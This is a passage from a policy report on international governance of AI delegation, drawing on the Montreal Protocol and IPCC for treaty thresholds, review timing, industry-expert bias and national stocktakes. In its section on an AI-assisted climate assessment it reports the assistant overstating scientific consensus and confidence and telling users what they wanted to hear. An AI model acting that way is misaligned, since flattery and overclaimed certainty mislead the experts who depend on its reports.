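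Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose work the International Science Council describes, think people have learned the wrong lessons from the Montreal Protocol. In their view, it succeeded partly because its institutions encouraged firms to test solutions where they would use them, and regular monitoring let the parties learn from the results. An alternatives panel could likewise encourage organizations to try different ways of delegating to AI and monitor the results. For example, one hospital might have its radiologists read every tenth scan before they see the AI's answer, and the panel could tell other hospitals whether this kept the radiologists' skills up.

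The ozone panel's advice is useful largely because governments need it to set deadlines. An AI panel that no government had asked for advice might produce good reports that nobody used, but it could at least make them easy to compare. Stanford's AI100 panel answers the same 12 questions in every edition and compares its answers with the previous panel's, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

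### Changing limits without a new treaty

No AI treaty has limits that governments could adjust. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, sets out principles and contains no numerical limits. In November 2026 Guterres asked governments to develop a "principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if governments met that deadline, the framework might not contain limits they could adjust.

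People who draft possible AI treaties have nevertheless thought about how to adjust them. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold because developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that once took 16 times the threshold could be matched four years later without exceeding it. One proposal has governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months.

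*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) divides the work of revising a treaty much as the Montreal Protocol does. A technical body could quickly change definitions and methods, subject to veto by an executive council, but changing the treaty's purposes would require a formal amendment. The draft also provides for a conference every three years, though this may be too slow, according to the paper itself.

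Limits on computation restrict how powerful models become, but not what people delegate to existing models. Scholefield and colleagues exclude labour-market effects from their review because the proposals don't directly apply to those effects. A treaty on delegation would need a different kind of limit, such as a list of decisions that a person must be able to reverse. Governments could adjust the limit by adding to the list.

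The EU's high-risk list works somewhat like this. The Commission can add a use without new legislation if it falls within one of eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed, though banning a use requires changing the law. The Commission can also remove uses from the list. The amending text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also requires it to adopt measures by August 2027 that can limit some duties where product-safety law already gives equal protection. Governments that want a fast procedure for tightening rules should expect others to use it to loosen them.

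### Experts who work for the industry

AI assessors can't rely mainly on universities and public institutes, as climate assessors can. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and universities produced 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022, when over 70% went to companies. The large developers published almost nothing about the effects of their models.

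The ozone technology panel also depends on company experts, and it limits their bias partly by putting rivals who want different answers on the same committee. AI developers compete over whose model an office uses, but they all benefit when offices use AI. An AI committee would therefore have to find its sceptics among the users, such as hospitals, courts, trade unions and firms that have tried AI and then stopped using it.

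Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. This disagreement might make the developers useful critics of each other's safety claims, but it gives none of them a reason to want offices to delegate less to AI.

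Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build agreement among scientists, and recommends learning from the IPCC's written policy on conflicts of interest. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks it can manage this conflict in much the same way as it manages conflicts in peer review. However, a reviewer with a personal conflict can hand the paper to someone else, which is harder to do when most of the available experts share the same interest.

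The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also liked the idea of a body modelled on the IPCC, but they expected developers to press it to play down the risks, as some governments have pressed the IPCC. The workshop report recommends a neutral centre where companies can share information about risks quickly. An alternatives panel could use it to learn, for instance, how often staff at different firms overrule the same model.

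### A stocktake of national plans

The Paris stocktake compares the sum of national plans with a temperature goal. Governments have no such goal for AI, and the last section explained why nobody could add up their plans. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked for comparable assessments without assuming that one approach would suit every country, according to WAM. Governments could start with a few questions that all of them answer:

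- Which public decisions does AI make or prepare?
- Who can reverse them?
- How long could each office keep working without its AI supplier, and when did it last try?

A stocktake could then report, for example, that 12 of 60 governments had tested whether their tax office could work for a week without AI. That finding would be about as precise as the Paris stocktake's findings on adaptation, and a finance minister might well want to know it. Governments could still ignore the result, as they can under the Paris Agreement.

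Governments could also leave the process, as the United States did when its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. A government's absence would do less damage to a stocktake of delegation than to one of emissions. The atmosphere mixes everyone's carbon dioxide, so the remaining countries can't solve the problem without the largest emitters. But Kenya can find out whether its tax office still works without AI even if the United States never checks its own.

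### How much changes between two reviews?

The ozone panels report every four years. If a measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between two reports by a factor of

2^(months between reports ÷ months per doubling).

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Published estimates of its doubling time include figures close to four months and seven months. If the time horizon were one hour at the time of one report and the next report came four years later, the faster rate would raise it to 4,096 hours (2¹²), or about two years of full-time work. The slower rate would raise it to about 116 hours, or about three working weeks.

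The concentration of carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year, from a level of about 426. It therefore changes very little over the same periods:

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | × 2.8 | × 1.8 | +0.3% |
| 1 year | × 8 | × 3.3 | +0.6% |
| 4 years | × 4,096 | × 116 | +2.4% |
| 7 years | × 2.1 million | × 4,096 | +4.3% |

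Nobody knows whether either rate can last for four years, so these factors aren't forecasts. A model that can do a task 4,096 times as long also isn't 4,096 times as dangerous. Even so, a chapter on what AI can do would probably be out of date long before the next edition replaced it.

Delegation has grown much more slowly than capability. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms that use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, a factor of 1.2. A measure that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach about 46% after four years. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, adoption is still below 10%, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

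The survey does not capture how much more work firms hand over after they first say yes, and delegation inside Anthropic seems to have grown much faster. But a review of delegation would not need to keep pace with every new model. It could report every few months on what AI can do, and every year or two on what people have handed over. Some of the most important changes, such as the retirement of staff who know the old way of working, are slow enough to review every four years.

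### Updates, yearly reports and early reviews

The International AI Safety Report has already published updates between its yearly editions, but an update can come too soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recalls the excitement in January over Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of the activity. A panel that had to report within days might have given governments an account written before that finding.

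Yearly technical reports, like the annual update of the climate indicators, are a safer remedy. For AI, researchers could ask the same survey questions each year and repeat the same tests of what people can do unaided. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) sets out a format in which a core group of countries would meet between the yearly summits to discuss an interim report on the state of the science. These meetings could give such work an audience.

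Company auditors have a similar arrangement. Their professional standards require a new audit plan at least once a year, and auditors in fast-changing industries often revise it every quarter. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes this combination as well suited to AI developers, because they can budget for the year and still respond to new risks.

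Governments could also agree beforehand on conditions that bring a review forward. For example, they might require a new report once a chosen measure of capability had grown eightfold since the last one, and after two years at the latest. Eightfold growth takes three doublings, so the report would be due after 12 months at the faster rate and after 21 months at the slower one. The two-year deadline would still matter if progress stalled, or if governments disagreed about whether a condition had been met, which they might do especially if the figures came from companies.

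The conditions would also have to fit the harm. The UN panel's first brief followed an incident, and according to the United Nations press release, it defines losing control as a situation in which people can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The tax office from the beginning of this report could stop its model on any day, but it would then be unable to collect taxes. A better condition for gradual delegation would be that several offices in a row had failed a test of working without AI.

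No remedy can make assessments faster than the research they review. An experiment on whether doctors recover a lost skill may take years, and until someone completes it, a yearly report can only repeat that the answer is unknown.

### Thirteen climate scientists and an AI assistant

Assessors spend much of their time reading and drafting, which AI might speed up. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 climate scientists, a group with long experience of leading IPCC reports and similar work. The topic, chosen because the evidence conflicts, was the stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic.

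The experiment ran for five weeks in November and December 2025. An assistant built on Google's Gemini models drafted an outline, and the scientists rewrote it. The assistant then searched a collection of about 1,660 papers and drafted the sections. The scientists revised the sections in groups, either by hand or by telling the assistant what to change. The assistant then merged them, and four of the scientists went over the whole text.

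The scientists produced a report of about 7,900 words, which went through 104 versions, and the software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work. They guessed that the job would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies that they worked two to four times as fast. But 31% of them put the gain at more than tenfold, which would mean that the job normally takes more than 465 hours. The software also did not record any proofreading they did elsewhere. The experiment is therefore better evidence that they saved time than of how much they saved.

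Buck and colleagues compared the assistant's draft of the report with the final text, sentence by sentence:

- draft sentences whose idea survived: 123 of 131, or 93.9%
- final sentences with no counterpart in the draft: 168 of 288, or 58.3%

They credit the scientists with the 58.3%. This probably overstates how much the scientists wrote themselves, because the assistant generated about 80% of the revisions. Gemini estimated that AI had supplied a quarter of the revised content, but Gemini was judging its own work.

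The assistant's most serious errors were about certainty. It claimed "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, which the scientists contradicted. It assigned medium confidence to the claim that people were causing the weakening, and the scientists lowered this to low. It also missed measurements suggesting that the circulation had been more stable than researchers had thought. In a survey afterwards, 62% of the scientists said they had seen the assistant tell users what they wanted to hear, and none fully trusted it.

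The study had no comparison group working without AI, and the researchers switched to a newer Gemini model after the outline. Google DeepMind staff and the 13 scientists wrote the paper together, so nobody independent judged the result.

Faster drafting would solve only part of the problem for the IPCC, because experts would still need eight weeks to review a draft and governments would still argue over the summary and the publication date. An assistant could save a larger share of the time spent on yearly reports and interim updates, which don't need government approval.

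### Delegating the review of delegation

A panel that used such an assistant to study delegation would be delegating some of its own judgement. It might also be relying on a company with an interest in the findings. Anthropic's index already has this problem, because Claude rates the work that Claude has done.

A review panel can sometimes use AI to study AI safely, just as a climate scientist can run a computer on coal power without making the temperature readings wrong. The danger arises when the AI influences the panel's judgement, for example by choosing which studies the panel reads or suggesting how confident it should be.

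The scientists in the experiment caught the assistant's errors because they had spent years reading research. If the next generation of scientists learns a field mainly from AI summaries, they may not notice when evidence is missing. According to The Standard, the Safety Report cites a study in which people corrected AI mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort or when they already trusted AI. A panel with a tight deadline would face both conditions.

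Panel members could limit the assistant's influence on their judgment by rating the evidence before they saw its rating, and by using models from competing developers. They could also write one chapter in five without AI and compare it with the others on time taken, sources used and confidence in the findings. If the unaided chapter became harder to write in each edition, the panel would have evidence of delegation's effects on its own work.

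### Few makers, many users

Leading AI development is more like the CFC industry than the burning of fossil fuels. A few companies in the United States and China build the most advanced models, which Smith says the AI100 panel also found. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could monitor computing power more easily than software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as involving more diverse actors than climate change does, which may be true of the people who use AI but not of the leading developers and chip makers.

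A government that limits CFC production also limits CFC use, because users eventually run out. AI models aren't used up, and once a company has published one for anyone to download, people can keep copying it even if the company closes, although they still need chips and electricity to run it. Millions of offices and households also decide for themselves whether to delegate to AI, so delegating is more like burning fuel.

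*The AI Risk Spectrum* names three conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success: a scientific consensus on the risk, alternative technologies, and payments that made joining fair to poorer countries. The first condition is doubtful, since governments signed while scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* also describes the science as unsettled in the 1980s. Doubts about gradual disempowerment therefore don't rule out an early agreement.

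The lack of a substitute is a bigger obstacle. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes that a single international body develop the most advanced AI, cites the replacement of CFCs and leaded petrol as precedents. In both cases another product did the same job. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and drivers could fill up with unleaded petrol. Nobody sells a product that does the work of AI without the delegation. The closest substitute may be AI that keeps people in practice, like the tutoring system that gave hints in the Turkish experiment. Developers could make money from such designs, but an office that wants to cut staff has little reason to buy them.

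Many governments also now treat AI as a source of military and economic strength, whereas few thought they would lose power by making fewer CFCs. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres warned in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. Each of the two countries may fear that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Some proposals for AI would do the same. Scholefield and colleagues describe one in which an international organisation certifies countries that enforce safety standards, and certified countries limit trade in AI products with the rest. At the Barbados summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they could sell in a market. Such rules put pressure on outsiders only if the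 members have something the outsiders need. A large group of countries could offer access to its customers. But the best models and many of the chips come from a few places, and if the governments there stayed out, members that refused to trade with them might mainly deprive themselves of those models and chips.
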